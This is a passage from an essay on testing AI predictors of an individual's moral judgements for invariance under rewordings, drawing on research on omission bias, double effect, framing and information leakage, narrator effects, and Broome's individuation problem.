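The students often defended the difference. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed, he just lets it grow". Another thought it was Ivan's responsibility to ask what was in the dressing. The most common defence concerned causation. Of 26 students who rated John's silence as less bad and gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that he did more to cause the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing and that this was a good reason to judge him more harshly. One student who saw no moral difference wrote that Ellen's silence was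 as bad as lying because "she is hindering justice".

Among the students who made a distinction, the gap between acts and omissions ranged from 1 point to 70, with a median of 25. A student with a 70-point gap would often give different yes-or-no verdicts on an act and the matching omission, but one with a 1-point gap might almost never do so. A tester who records only that Ana "holds the distinction" therefore leaves out most of what someone would need to predict her verdicts.

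Students' answers to the two stories were also only weakly related. The correlation between making the distinction in John's case and making it in Ellen's was 0.33, so we couldn't tell from a single question about salad dressing how a student would judge false testimony, let alone euthanasia.

The details of a story also affect people's judgements. In Spranca and colleagues' second experiment, the story said explicitly that John was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it himself. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, only 10 still judged the recommendation to be worse. Spranca and colleagues caution that the drop may have other causes, because they had also changed the question and left out the outcome. Still, a third of the 35 students who saw equal intentions in at least one story made the distinction, so beliefs about intentions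 can't fully explain it.

A few people gave the distinction a great deal of weight. In a medical case, an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that would prevent this had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. People rated doing nothing above treatment in 13% of comparisons, though it was more dangerous. When the percentages were swapped, they rated treatment, now the more dangerous option, above doing nothing in only 2%. For some people, then, an objection to acting can outweigh a real difference in expected harm. OMIT's scoring cannot distinguish such a person from a model that merely tends to avoid answering "yes".

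A simple preference for leaving things as they are does not explain these results either. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron used scenarios in which something changes unless a person acts, and people still preferred inaction. The deer is such a case when the friend is ready to kill it, because someone who wanted to keep things as they were would have to stop him.

The finding that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions seems reliable. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, found it again when each person read only one version of a case. This design shows the effect in groups, but it can't show which individuals hold the distinction.

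Spranca and colleagues call this a bias, which they define as a way of thinking that prevents us from achieving our goals, and they say it can be present "even in someone who does not acknowledge it after reflection". They think acts and omissions are morally equivalent when intentions, knowledge and outcomes are the same. But they concede that people might make better judgements overall by sticking to the distinction, in which case doing so would not necessarily be an error.

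This definition may help us decide whether people judge well, but a tester can't use it to check whether a predictor gets Ana's judgement right. If she reflects carefully and stands by the distinction, it is part of her considered judgement, even if Spranca and colleagues are correct that she would do more good without it.

### An objection to killing or a liking for "no"

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder extended this research to language models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They used paired versions of 13 scenarios from earlier studies of people, and Lee and colleagues report that the models showed a stronger omission bias than people. Lee and colleagues adopted Cheung and colleagues' definition, under which only "no, no" counts as omission bias. They built OMIT partly because 13 scenarios and a few model families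 were too few to compare models or types of conflict.

If models answer "no, no" more often than people, they can't all be accurately reproducing a typical person's view. But the comparison doesn't show why they give the extra "no" answers. In OMIT, "no" is always the answer that favours inaction, so a model slightly biased towards the word "no" will appear to object to acting, even if it doesn't represent the difference between killing and letting die.

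*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows how serious this confusion can be. Testers often check a yes-or-no judgement by reversing the question, asking "do you approve?" and then "do you oppose?". If the answers don't mirror each other, the model may favour a particular word, whichever option comes first, or one of the verdicts. Huang varied the question, the order of the options and the answer labels separately, in 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

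The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from wording and position. Several of the newest models changed their answers very little when Huang reversed the question, which would normally count as a pass, but they still favoured one verdict in a way that changing the words and their order could not reveal. A conventional reversed question can therefore miss a real moral leaning as well as suggest a false one.

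Huang's reversals keep the situation the same, whereas OMIT also changes what the friend is about to do, so these results don't prove that OMIT's "no, no" answers come from a bias toward the word "no". The same models answered "no, no" much less often on the scenarios that Lee and colleagues rejected, which is some evidence against a constant bias. The models could still be biased toward "no" when they are otherwise undecided.

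Other results from OMIT are hard to explain as a moral view at all. Lee and colleagues asked the models to give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and then answer the original question. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of "no, no" from 49% to 96%, even though the details about the deer and the friend stayed the same.

It would be better to ask each question in both directions. If the friend is waiting, a tester can ask "Will you have him do it?" and, separately, "Will you leave the deer as it is?" If he is ready, the questions become "Will you stop him?" and "Will you let him go ahead?" Someone with Ana's view chooses inaction all four times, answering "no" twice and "yes" twice. A model that is merely biased towards "no" answers "no" four times. Huang also had models state their decisions in free text for another model to transcribe. Two families of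 transcribing models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored, so it seems practical to drop the yes-or-no format.

### Is the distinction itself a framing effect?

*Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (Tamara Horowitz, *Ethics*, 1998) raises a more fundamental objection to Ana's view. It argues that the act-omission distinction is a product of the same psychology as the disease problem. If Horowitz is right, a tester might feel entitled to treat the swap as irrelevant whatever Ana says.

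The philosopher Warren Quinn had defended the distinction, often called doing versus allowing harm, with thought experiments about rescues. Suppose you can save either five people in one place or one person in another. Most people think you may save the five. Now suppose you can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people think you may not drive over that person. One person dies and five live in both cases, so killing someone seems worse than failing to save them.

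Horowitz offers a different explanation based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. The person on the road will live if you stay away, so their death counts as a loss. The person you don't rescue is already facing death, so saving them would count as a gain, and by leaving them you only fail to provide it. Colombo (2018) sets out the argument in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*. On this account, what people call doing harm is just a loss from one reference point, and what they call allowing harm is the absence of a gain from another. A change of phrasing can move the reference point, so the distinction would have no moral importance of its own.

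This explanation fits the disease problem, where the wording alone determines whether 200 survivors look like a gain. It fits the rescues less well, because however they are described, the person on the road will live if you stay away and the other person will die unless you come. The deer case is similar, since whether the friend will act without you doesn't depend on the wording either. Prospect theory might explain why people respond to such facts, but they would still be responding to facts rather than to wording.

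The choice of reference point is also a problem. In the story about the tennis final, Ivan is healthy before dinner in every ending, so the stomach ache is a loss to him whether or not John recommends the dressing. Most of the students still judged the recommendation worse. Horowitz's defenders could reply that once Ivan has ordered the dressing himself, the reference point becomes a night with a stomach ache, and John's silence merely fails to improve on it. But then the reference point is whatever would happen if John did nothing. That is very close to the distinction between doing and allowing, so it's no longer clear which idea explains the other.

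The psychological evidence does not decide the question either. Spranca and colleagues argued that aversion to losses can't be the full explanation, because some people preferred a 20% risk from doing nothing to a 15% risk from treatment. Their argument depends on how people count the risks. If people count avoiding the 20% risk as a gain and the 15% risk as a loss, and losses count double, treatment offers a gain of 20 against a loss of 30, and they would refuse it. Aversion to losses could therefore produce the same answers.

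Kamm replied to this use of psychology in the same journal, in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998). Colombo divides the version of the argument in Kamm's 2007 book *Intricate Ethics* into two claims. One is that gains and losses describe how people end up, whereas doing and allowing describe how someone brought that about, so neither pair can replace the other. For example, a person can lose something because you took it or because you failed to stop a thief. This claim seems right, and it is enough to block the complete reduction, but aversion to losses could still explain a good part of why the distinction between doing and allowing feels compelling.

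Kamm also claims that framing does not affect the distinction when we apply it properly. In the disease problem, the disease kills people, and whichever programme you choose, you only allow the deaths. Someone who thinks carefully should see this under both wordings. Kamm relies on a definition of doing harm as imposing on what belongs to another person. Colombo objects that this definition is supposed to come from our intuitions about cases, so it can't be used to dismiss the inconvenient ones.

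Colombo suggests instead that the wording changes how people classify the same programme. "200 people will be saved" sounds like doing good while allowing some deaths, and "400 people will die" sounds like doing harm. Both this suggestion and prospect theory would explain the usual choices, and Colombo has no experiment that distinguishes them. Colombo also reads too much into the problem's wording, at one point describing the second programme as "killing" 400 people when the wording is only that they will die.

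Kamm's point is useful for Ana even if Colombo is right about how people tend to read the problem. Ana objects to initiating a killing, but she initiates none in either disease wording, so her objection gives her no reason to answer the two differently. If the word "die" misled her into thinking that she did initiate one, she would presumably want to correct her answer. Her belief in the act-omission distinction therefore does not excuse every inconsistency in her answers about cases where somebody dies.

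The most important reply for a test of Ana's predictor is Mark van Roojen's *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999). He argues that Horowitz misunderstands the role of higher-order reflection on our intuitive judgements in moral thinking. When we ask whether to trust a first reaction, we can consider, among other things, a psychological account of where it came from, but that account doesn't settle the answer in advance.

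Reflection may only produce excuses for what people already felt, as it may have for the students who wrote about seeds and causes. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether the distinction is true, but less serious for a tester, who wants to know what Ana would stand by. The tester can explain Horowitz's theory to her, show her the deer and the disease problem together, and ask whether she still thinks ordering the death is harder to justify. If she drops the distinction, the swap belongs in her invariance set for cases like this. If she keeps it, a flag on "no, no" is a false alarm, even if Horowitz is right about where her intuition came from.

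### A directional test for the deer

If Ana keeps the distinction, the tester can still check the predictor in one direction. Let E(x) be 1 if the predictor's answer leads to the deer's death and 0 if it doesn't. A "yes" produces a 1 when the friend is waiting, and a "no" produces a 1 when he is ready. If Ana would go as far as ordering the killing, she should also be willing to let it happen, so the tester raises a flag only when:

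E(friend waits) > E(friend is ready)

Only "yes, yes" breaks this rule. If Ana would never order a killing, however badly the deer was suffering, the tester can be stricter and flag any "yes" when the friend is waiting.

The choice of test greatly changes the results from OMIT. None of those models was trying to predict Ana, and her view may not apply to every scenario, but this comparison assumes for illustration that it does. A test that requires the same outcome in both versions flags Gemma-3-12B on 56% of scenarios, the highest rate of the eight models in the main test. The directional test flags it on 0.9% (two of 218), the lowest rate. Gemini-2.0-flash, which has the lowest omission-bias rate in the main test, has the highest rate under the directional test, at 22.7%.

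An attempt to reduce omission bias can also make a model worse by Ana's standards. When Lee and colleagues prompted the eight models to think step by step, the average rate of "no, no" fell from 30% to 14%, but "yes, yes" rose from 6% to 14%. Of 517 cases in which a model had answered "no, no", 73 became "yes, yes". Lee and colleagues warn that this change is not an improvement. In a model meant to predict Ana's judgements, it would replace an answer she might well give with one that makes no sense on her view.

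To catch a predictor that passes by always answering "no", the tester can vary how badly the deer is hurt. As its injuries get worse, d rises, and Ana's answers should move from "no, yes" through "no, no" to "yes, no" without going back. She only has to judge the two extremes herself. If she says she would stop the friend from killing a deer with a bruised leg, and would order the death of one certain to die in agony, a predictor that always answers "no" gets both cases wrong.

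The test also needs to state which cases it covers. In one example that Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5 when instructing it to write their pairs, you owe an old debt to a relative and decide either whether to start a bank transfer or whether to cancel one you have already scheduled. Ana's objection to initiating a killing has no bearing on this, so it can't justify predicting that she would neither start the transfer nor cancel it. She may think that cancelling a payment is worse than never making one, but the tester would have to ask her about that separately.

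## Wording and narration that signal what someone intends

Changing whether the friend waits or gets ready to kill the deer changes the facts of the case, so nobody would mistake it for a paraphrase. Smaller edits can look like paraphrases and still change what a reader believes. Suppose a nurse gives a dying man a large dose of morphine, and he dies that night. In one version, she gave it "to stop his pain, knowing that it might kill him". In another, she gave it "to end his life and so stop his pain". The nurse, the dose and the death are the same, but she sets out to kill her patient only in the second version.

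A rewording can also keep the nurse's purpose the same but change what a reader learns about someone else. A colleague who says she "eased his passing" probably thinks better of her than one who says she "finished him off", and either colleague may know something the reader doesn't. If the nurse tells the story herself, the reader has to decide how much to trust her account of her motives. So before adding a rewording to Ana's invariance set, a tester should check whether it changes the agent's apparent intention, what the words reveal about the speaker, or who is telling the story.

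### What the agent meant to happen

Many people think it is worse to harm someone as a means to a goal than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people's judgements follow it and whether people can explain that they do. They collected ratings from 332 visitors to a website, using stories that differed in one feature at a time. In four of the stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people:

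- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, so that his body slows the boxcar.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop a man from falling in the same way, but he doesn't.
- Frank pushes a man off the footbridge with his own hands.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever drops a man in front of it.

In every story one man is hit and five people live. Evan differs from Jeff in whether he acts, from Frank in whether he touches the man, and from Dennis in whether the man's death is part of the plan. Evan needs the man to be hit, but Dennis's plan would work just as well if nobody fell.

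Participants rated each choice from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). On average, they rated Jeff's choice 0.70 points more permissible than Evan's, and Dennis's 0.50 points more permissible. They rated Evan's choice 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's. Cushman and colleagues used 18 such pairs, six for each principle, and found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction in 17 of them.

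These averages are little help in predicting any one person's judgement, so someone would have to ask Ana for hers. The differences between Evan's and Dennis's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.68, more than three times the average difference, so many participants probably rated the two men the same or in the opposite order.

### Why Ana may be unable to list her own distinctions

The second half of the study shows what could go wrong if we simply asked Ana to list the differences that matter to her. Cushman and colleagues showed participants, side by side, pairs they had rated in line with one of the principles, reminded them which choice they had rated as more permissible, and asked why. They sorted 526 answers as follows. The columns add up to more than 100% because an answer could fall into more than one row.

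| Participant's answer | Acting or not acting | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a difference that accounts for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a difference that doesn't account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Was unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a mistake, or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

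The people who sorted the answers often disagreed about which ones belonged in the second row, so those figures are the least reliable.

Participants could usually explain why they had judged an act more harshly than an omission. They could rarely explain the distinction between means and side effects, although their ratings had just followed it. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) studied the doctrine of double effect in a larger web sample and also found a gap between people's judgements and their explanations.

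If Ana is like these participants, her list will probably leave out the difference between means and side effects. A tester who relies on the list will then put that change in her invariance set and flag any predictor that gives different judgements for Evan and Dennis. Some of those flags would be false alarms, because people who can't name a distinction don't necessarily reject it. Only 17% of the answers about means and side effects denied a moral difference.

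The results for physical contact suggest that it would also be a mistake for the tester to avoid this by ignoring what Ana says and recording every distinction in her ratings. Participants could usually name contact as the difference between their answers, but some then rejected that distinction. One wrote about having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". If Ana reacted that way, she would presumably judge Evan and Frank alike on reflection, and a predictor that copied her first ratings would be wrong.

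Cushman and colleagues say that participants often rejected the contact principle as morally invalid, but only 13% did so. They may also have been thinking of the 32% who claimed a mistake or brought in outside facts. Some of those people may really have pressed the wrong button, but participants gave that excuse for about 9% of the pairs they had judged for means or contact and only 5% of those for acts and omissions. Real slips should have been about equally common for all three, so participants probably invented some of the excuses on the spot.

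A better method is to give Ana the pair, ask her an open question, and then suggest possible reasons. If she can't say why she prefers Dennis's choice, the tester can point out that Evan needed the man to be hit and Dennis didn't. She may recognise this as her reason, or she may decide that it shouldn't count. She might also accept any reason that sounds respectable, so the tester should offer one that can't explain her answers, such as the number of people who die. If she accepts that one as well, her agreement is only weak evidence of her actual reason.

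The tester should also ask Ana what she thinks happened in each story. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects also affect people's nonmoral judgements about events, and they give evidence that these nonmoral differences help to produce the moral ones. So Ana might honestly deny having any rule about side effects and still judge Dennis less harshly, because she doesn't think he was trying to hurt anyone. Asking her what Dennis was trying to do would reveal this, even if asking about her moral principles didn't.

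Cushman and colleagues had to redesign the railway to turn a means into a side effect. In the nurse's case, changing a few words is enough, and a program that writes paraphrases could easily do that by accident. A tester who allows paraphrases should therefore check whether each person still has the same purpose in the edited text, especially around words such as "to", "so that", "knowing that" and "even though".

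### What a choice of words reveals about the speaker

Two sentences can describe the same facts, with the same intentions, and still give a listener different information. In an experiment Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson published in 2003, people described a four-ounce cup filled to the two-ounce line. According to the Joyful Public Speaking blog post *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% called it half full if it had been empty before, but only 31% did if it had been full. The other 69% called it half empty.

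A listener can use this to infer how the cup started out. Suppose you think it equally likely that the cup started out empty or full, and someone tells you it is half full. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it started out empty is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.31), or about 74%. If they had called it half empty, the probability would have been 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.69), or about 15%. The two descriptions are true in the same circumstances, but which one you hear should affect how likely you think it is that the cup started out empty.

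Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent if a listener can draw no inference relevant to the choice from the speaker's decision to use one and not the other. They argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are equivalent in this sense. In a later chapter, Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give the general rule. Let C be some background fact, and let "A" and "B" be the two descriptions a speaker might use:

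if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true, hearing "A" is better evidence for C than hearing "B". If C matters to the decision, a sensible listener can respond differently to "A" and "B".

Sher and McKenzie argue that logically equivalent statements A and B can reasonably lead to different decisions, because learning that a speaker said "A" isn't equivalent to learning that a speaker said "B". This is their reply to the objection that anything that follows from A also follows from B, so knowing either should lead to the same decision. An experimenter can't put the bare fact A into a participant's head, they point out, so the participant learns only that a speaker said it.

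Another experiment tested whether speakers leak information without a cup that visibly fills or empties. Participants rolled a die with black and white faces six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black face, compared with 36% if it had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they would expect.

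Listeners seem to pick up on this. In another experiment, the experimenter asked participants to pour water from a full glass into an empty one, then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. They chose the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Their answers to later questions suggested that they didn't know the experiment was about wording.

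The same reasoning applies to medical statistics. If people mention mortality more readily when it is unusually high, a patient who doesn't know the usual figures has some reason to worry on hearing "20% mortality" instead of "80% survival". A speaker's wording may also reveal their opinion. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one, with the same proportion of successful projects, and then describe it to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to report a success rate for the brilliant team and a failure rate for the hopeless one. A supervisor who hears only the success rate can reasonably suspect that the speaker is impressed.

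Sher and McKenzie are more cautious about choices between a certain result and a gamble. In a preliminary experiment on the disease problem, 81% of people who preferred the certain programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But they say the evidence is too limited to show how much of the usual framing effect this difference in wording could justify.

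### When a leak excuses a changed verdict

Information leakage may justify a changed answer, but the person may have changed it for some other reason. Shoppers rate minced beef more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out two explanations. One is that "lean" has nicer associations. The other is that shoppers take each phrase as a hint about ordinary beef, and infer from "75% lean" that most beef is less lean. If Ana is responding to the associations, she would probably disown the effect, and a flag would be correct, but a flag may be a false alarm if she is inferring that the beef is better than average.

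To find out which it is, the tester can state the information that the wording would otherwise imply. Both labels could add that ordinary beef is 75% lean, or 25% fat. Ana then doesn't need to infer what ordinary beef is like, so if she still prefers the "lean" label, the word's associations are the more likely explanation.

It also matters who chose the words. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, point out that framed descriptions usually come from another person, whose choice of words tends to convey useful information. In an invariance test, the choice conveys nothing, because a program produces both versions whatever the facts are. If the tester tells Ana that a coin toss decided between "half full" and "half empty", neither phrase is evidence, and she should treat them alike. But if people later use the predictor on cases written by a colleague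 or a relative, the wording will again convey information. The same rewording can therefore belong in her invariance set for computer-generated cases but not for cases that people describe.

How much Ana learns from the wording also depends on how far she trusts the speaker. A butcher would presumably call the beef lean however it compared with other beef, so she may learn nothing from the label. She might discount "finished him off" from one of the nurse's colleagues if she knew that colleague had wanted the nurse's job.

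### "Should do it" and "should not refuse to do it"

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested how 23 language models respond to logically equivalent wordings. They gave the models 14 ethical dilemmas from areas such as medicine, business and war, and asked whether they agreed with a proposed decision. They worded each proposal in four ways: "should [action]", "should not [action]", "[goal] even if [action]" and "not [goal] if [action]". Each model answered every version about 30 times, which produced 39,975 usable answers.

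In their introduction, Elkins and Chun give an example of a failed invariance test, in which a model accepts that some people "should do A" but rejects that they "should not refuse to do A". The pair isn't one of the four patterns they tested, but it shows how easily a change in grammar can add something to a case, since "refuse" suggests that someone asked.

If a doctor has treated a man for a knife wound, "The doctor should tell the police" leaves open whether the police already know about the wound. "The doctor should not refuse to tell the police" suggests that an officer has already asked her. If Ana thinks doctors should keep such wounds private unless the police officially ask about them, she could disagree with the first statement and agree with the second. She could also give the pair of answers that Elkins and Chun describe as a failure. For example, she may believe that a man should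 apologise to his sister, but that he may refuse if she demands it, because a forced apology is worth nothing.

Their other example compares "should withdraw retirement savings early" with "should not keep retirement savings locked up". They report that some models change their recommendation between the two wordings 80% of the time. The wordings differ in tone. People who call money "locked up" usually think its owner should be able to use it, so the second phrase suggests an opinion. A financial adviser still shouldn't reverse a recommendation because of a client's choice of verb, but a predictor of Ana's judgement might have to take the wording into account if she valued the speaker's opinion.

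The scoring of the four tested patterns raises a different problem. To compare answers, Elkins and Chun convert each one into support for the action or opposition to it. Agreeing with "should" counts as support, and so does disagreeing with "should not". For each dilemma they then calculate the

Syntactic Variation Index = highest rate of support − lowest rate of support

across the four patterns. A score of 0 means that wording made no difference, and a score of 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.52.

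Suppose Ana thinks an action is permissible but optional. She disagrees both that the person should do it and that the person should not. The conversion turns the first answer into opposition and the second into support, so a predictor that represents her perfectly gets the worst possible score. The result is the same if she considers both decisions acceptable and agrees with both. Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas that seemed to them to have no obvious right answer, and "either would be all right" is a natural view of such dilemmas.

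The "even if" pattern can also change the apparent intention. A proposal to "save the jobs even if it means skipping a safety check" includes a purpose and presents the skipped check as something to accept in achieving it. A proposal that the manager "should skip the safety check" doesn't include the purpose, although the description of the dilemma may supply it. Anyone who cares about the difference between Evan and Dennis could reasonably want to know which proposal they were judging.

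These results don't show that the models were representing subtle moral views. The small open-source models varied 2.2 times as much as the commercial ones, and earlier research has shown that language models often mishandle the word "not", so poor reading seems likely to explain much of that gap. Elkins and Chun also report that some models supported an action 80 to 97% of the time when the proposal was not to do it. They consider this a sign of the same weakness, but a model that consistently favoured the action would also reject a proposal not to do it. We need the model's answer to the positive version to distinguish between these explanations.

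A tester could remove most of these doubts by offering three answers, "required", "optional" and "wrong", and stating in every version whether anyone has asked for the action. If a predictor then answered that telling the police was "required" under one wording and "wrong" under another, the difference would be hard to defend as Ana's own judgement.

### Who tells the story

A change of narrator can affect every sentence in a case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured its effect on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, though they could also decline to give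 a verdict. They made 129,156 judgements of the rewritten posts.

Surface changes, such as a different time of day or one extra irrelevant sentence, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, while changes of viewpoint altered 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the surface changes but not under the change of viewpoint. Verdicts that no one was at fault were the most likely to change.

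The models also disagreed with themselves 4 to 13% of the time when they judged the original posts repeatedly, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard most of the verdict changes after surface edits as noise. That comparison may slightly overstate the noise, because they define self-agreement as three identical verdicts in three runs but count a flip when one new verdict differs from the most common of those three. If a model varies between only two verdicts, one new run will differ from the majority between a third and two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. Noise alone would then flip roughly 1 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of the 7.5% may be a real response to trivial edits, but the 24.3% is far above both estimates of noise.

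The 24.3% should not all be attributed to the narrator, because only one of the two viewpoint rewrites told the story in the third person, about "the main person". The other kept the first person, removed the forum's slang and conventions, and ended with "Am I at fault?". Both removed signs that the text came from a particular forum, and the models were very sensitive to how the task was presented. In a separate comparison, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, or where the instructions appeared, and the verdicts agreed just 67.6% of the time.

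### When a first-person account is evidence

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. That is good evidence that the quarrels were the same, but a reader may still have more reason to believe one version than another. "I missed my sister's wedding because I was too ill to travel" is an excuse from someone who wants a favourable verdict. In "The main person missed their sister's wedding because they were too ill to travel", an apparently neutral narrator presents the illness as a fact. If Ana distrusts excuses, she might blame the writer of the first version and forgive the person described in the second.

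An admission can have the opposite effect. "I screamed at her in front of the guests" is hard to doubt when it comes from the person who screamed, and mentioning it may be a sign of regret. An observer's report of the same scream could be exaggerated and isn't evidence of regret. Narrators know their own intentions better than anyone else does, but they also have the most to gain from misreporting them. If the nurse writes "I only wanted to stop his pain", Ana has to decide whether to believe her, whereas the same claim from an impersonal narrator seems to settle the matter.

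Sher and McKenzie's rule helps show when the narrator gives Ana evidence. She must be unsure about something that affects her verdict, such as whether the illness was genuine, and must think the answer affects how likely this narrator is to tell the story this way. Someone who accepts every statement in a case as true, as people often do with philosophers' examples, has no such doubts. For them, a change of narrator may belong in the invariance set unless they care about things like remorse.

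The tester could also ask Ana to put herself in that position by telling her that both versions are accurate and that a computer changed the pronouns. If she still blames the first-person narrator more, distrust can't explain it, and she may want to correct one of her answers. If the tester doesn't tell her this, it seems unfair to hold her predictor to a standard she had no reason to follow herself.

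Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added short remarks designed to push the verdict in one direction, and almost anyone would count some of these as evidence. When the narrator disclosed a pattern by saying "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", the models blamed the narrator more, and a person judging the quarrel might well do the same. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds much less information, yet it often backfired and made the models less favourable to the narrator. Some readers take a remark like that as a sign of guilt or arrogance, while others would want to ignore it, so the tester has to ask which kind of reader Ana is.

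### Siding with whoever tells the story

A predictor can also side with the narrator for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) measured this with ELEPHANT, a benchmark of everyday requests for advice that checks whether a model sides with the narrator when the same conflict is told from each person's perspective. A small Gemma model did so 45.3% of the time.

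An ordinary invariance test can miss a predictor's bias toward the narrator. Suppose two sisters quarrel about a wedding, each describes the quarrel to the predictor, and the output is "you are not at fault" both times. A tester who compares only the wording will record a pass, even though each verdict favours a different sister. The tester needs to record the name of the sister found at fault. If the older sister is at fault in her own account, she should still be at fault when the younger sister tells the story, so the verdict on the narrator has to reverse. Clearing both sisters is reasonable only if neither did anything wrong.

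Ana might also believe each sister if she heard only one side at a time, particularly if each left out the worst of her own behaviour. But her considered judgement would draw on both accounts, and once she had read both, she couldn't think each sister was solely to blame. So the tester should make sure both accounts contain the same events, or give the predictor both before asking for a verdict. A predictor that weighs evidence the way Ana does might discount excuses and give weight to admissions whichever sister is speaking, while one that merely favours the narrator accepts both sisters' excuses.

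De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues hoped that rewarding the Gemma model for good moral arguments would lead to better judgements; consistency wasn't their goal in itself. The model wrote competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it preferred. After training, reversing the order of a dilemma's options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of highly ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But it still sided with the narrator from both perspectives 44.0% of the time, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

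They improved consistency even more without training, by putting four worked examples in the prompt. Carefully chosen examples reduced the changes due to the order of the options to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing of the problem in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%. With four arbitrary examples, order changed only 4.3% of the verdicts, but the model sided with the narrator 48.8% of the time. Someone who tested only by reversing the options would have preferred that version to the trained one.

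## Maurice's holiday: can any difference be declared relevant?

By now Ana has a possible excuse for almost any pair of conflicting answers. She might care whether she orders a death or only allows it, what the nurse was trying to do, or who is telling the story. These can all be good reasons, but someone defending a bad predictor could offer the same kind of excuse every time it failed a test. The philosopher John Broome raised a similar problem for theories of rational choice, using the example of Maurice, who is choosing a holiday.

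Maurice has three options and considers them two at a time:

- Offered Rome or mountaineering, he goes to Rome.
- Offered home or Rome, he stays at home.
- Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could climb.

Maurice's preferences break the rule of transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so he should prefer home to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to home.

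### How the circle disappears

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains how Maurice could defend himself. He can say that "home" covers two different outcomes. Let Hᵣ be staying at home after turning down Rome, and Hₘ be staying at home after turning down the mountains. Only Hₘ makes him a coward. If R is Rome, M is mountaineering and ">" means "Maurice prefers", his three choices become:

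Hᵣ > R > M > Hₘ

Maurice's preferences now form a ranking instead of a cycle, so he has broken no rule. Philosophers use the term "problem of individuation" for the question of when to count two outcomes as different.

Maurice's defence sounds reasonable, since people do care about being cowards. But if he labels every outcome with the holiday he turned down to get it, his three choices involve six different outcomes, such as "Rome instead of home" and "Rome instead of mountaineering", and each appears in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two comparisons, so Maurice could not violate it even if he chose by tossing a coin.

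Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that decision theorists had noticed it earlier. In 1968 Howard Raiffa complained that after a redescription of this kind "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that, without any constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms", which leaves a theory that yields no predictions or advice.

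An invariance test can become empty in the same way. Suppose a predictor outputs that Ana would order the deer's death on a Tuesday but not on a Wednesday. The tester flags the change, and the developer replies that the day of the week must matter to Ana. In the notation from the start, whenever P(x) differs from P(t(x)), the developer claims that J(x) also differs from J(t(x)), or that the case lies outside the range D. If the tester accepts this reply every time, every flag counts as a false alarm, and even a predictor that answers at random can't fail.

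### Broome's rule

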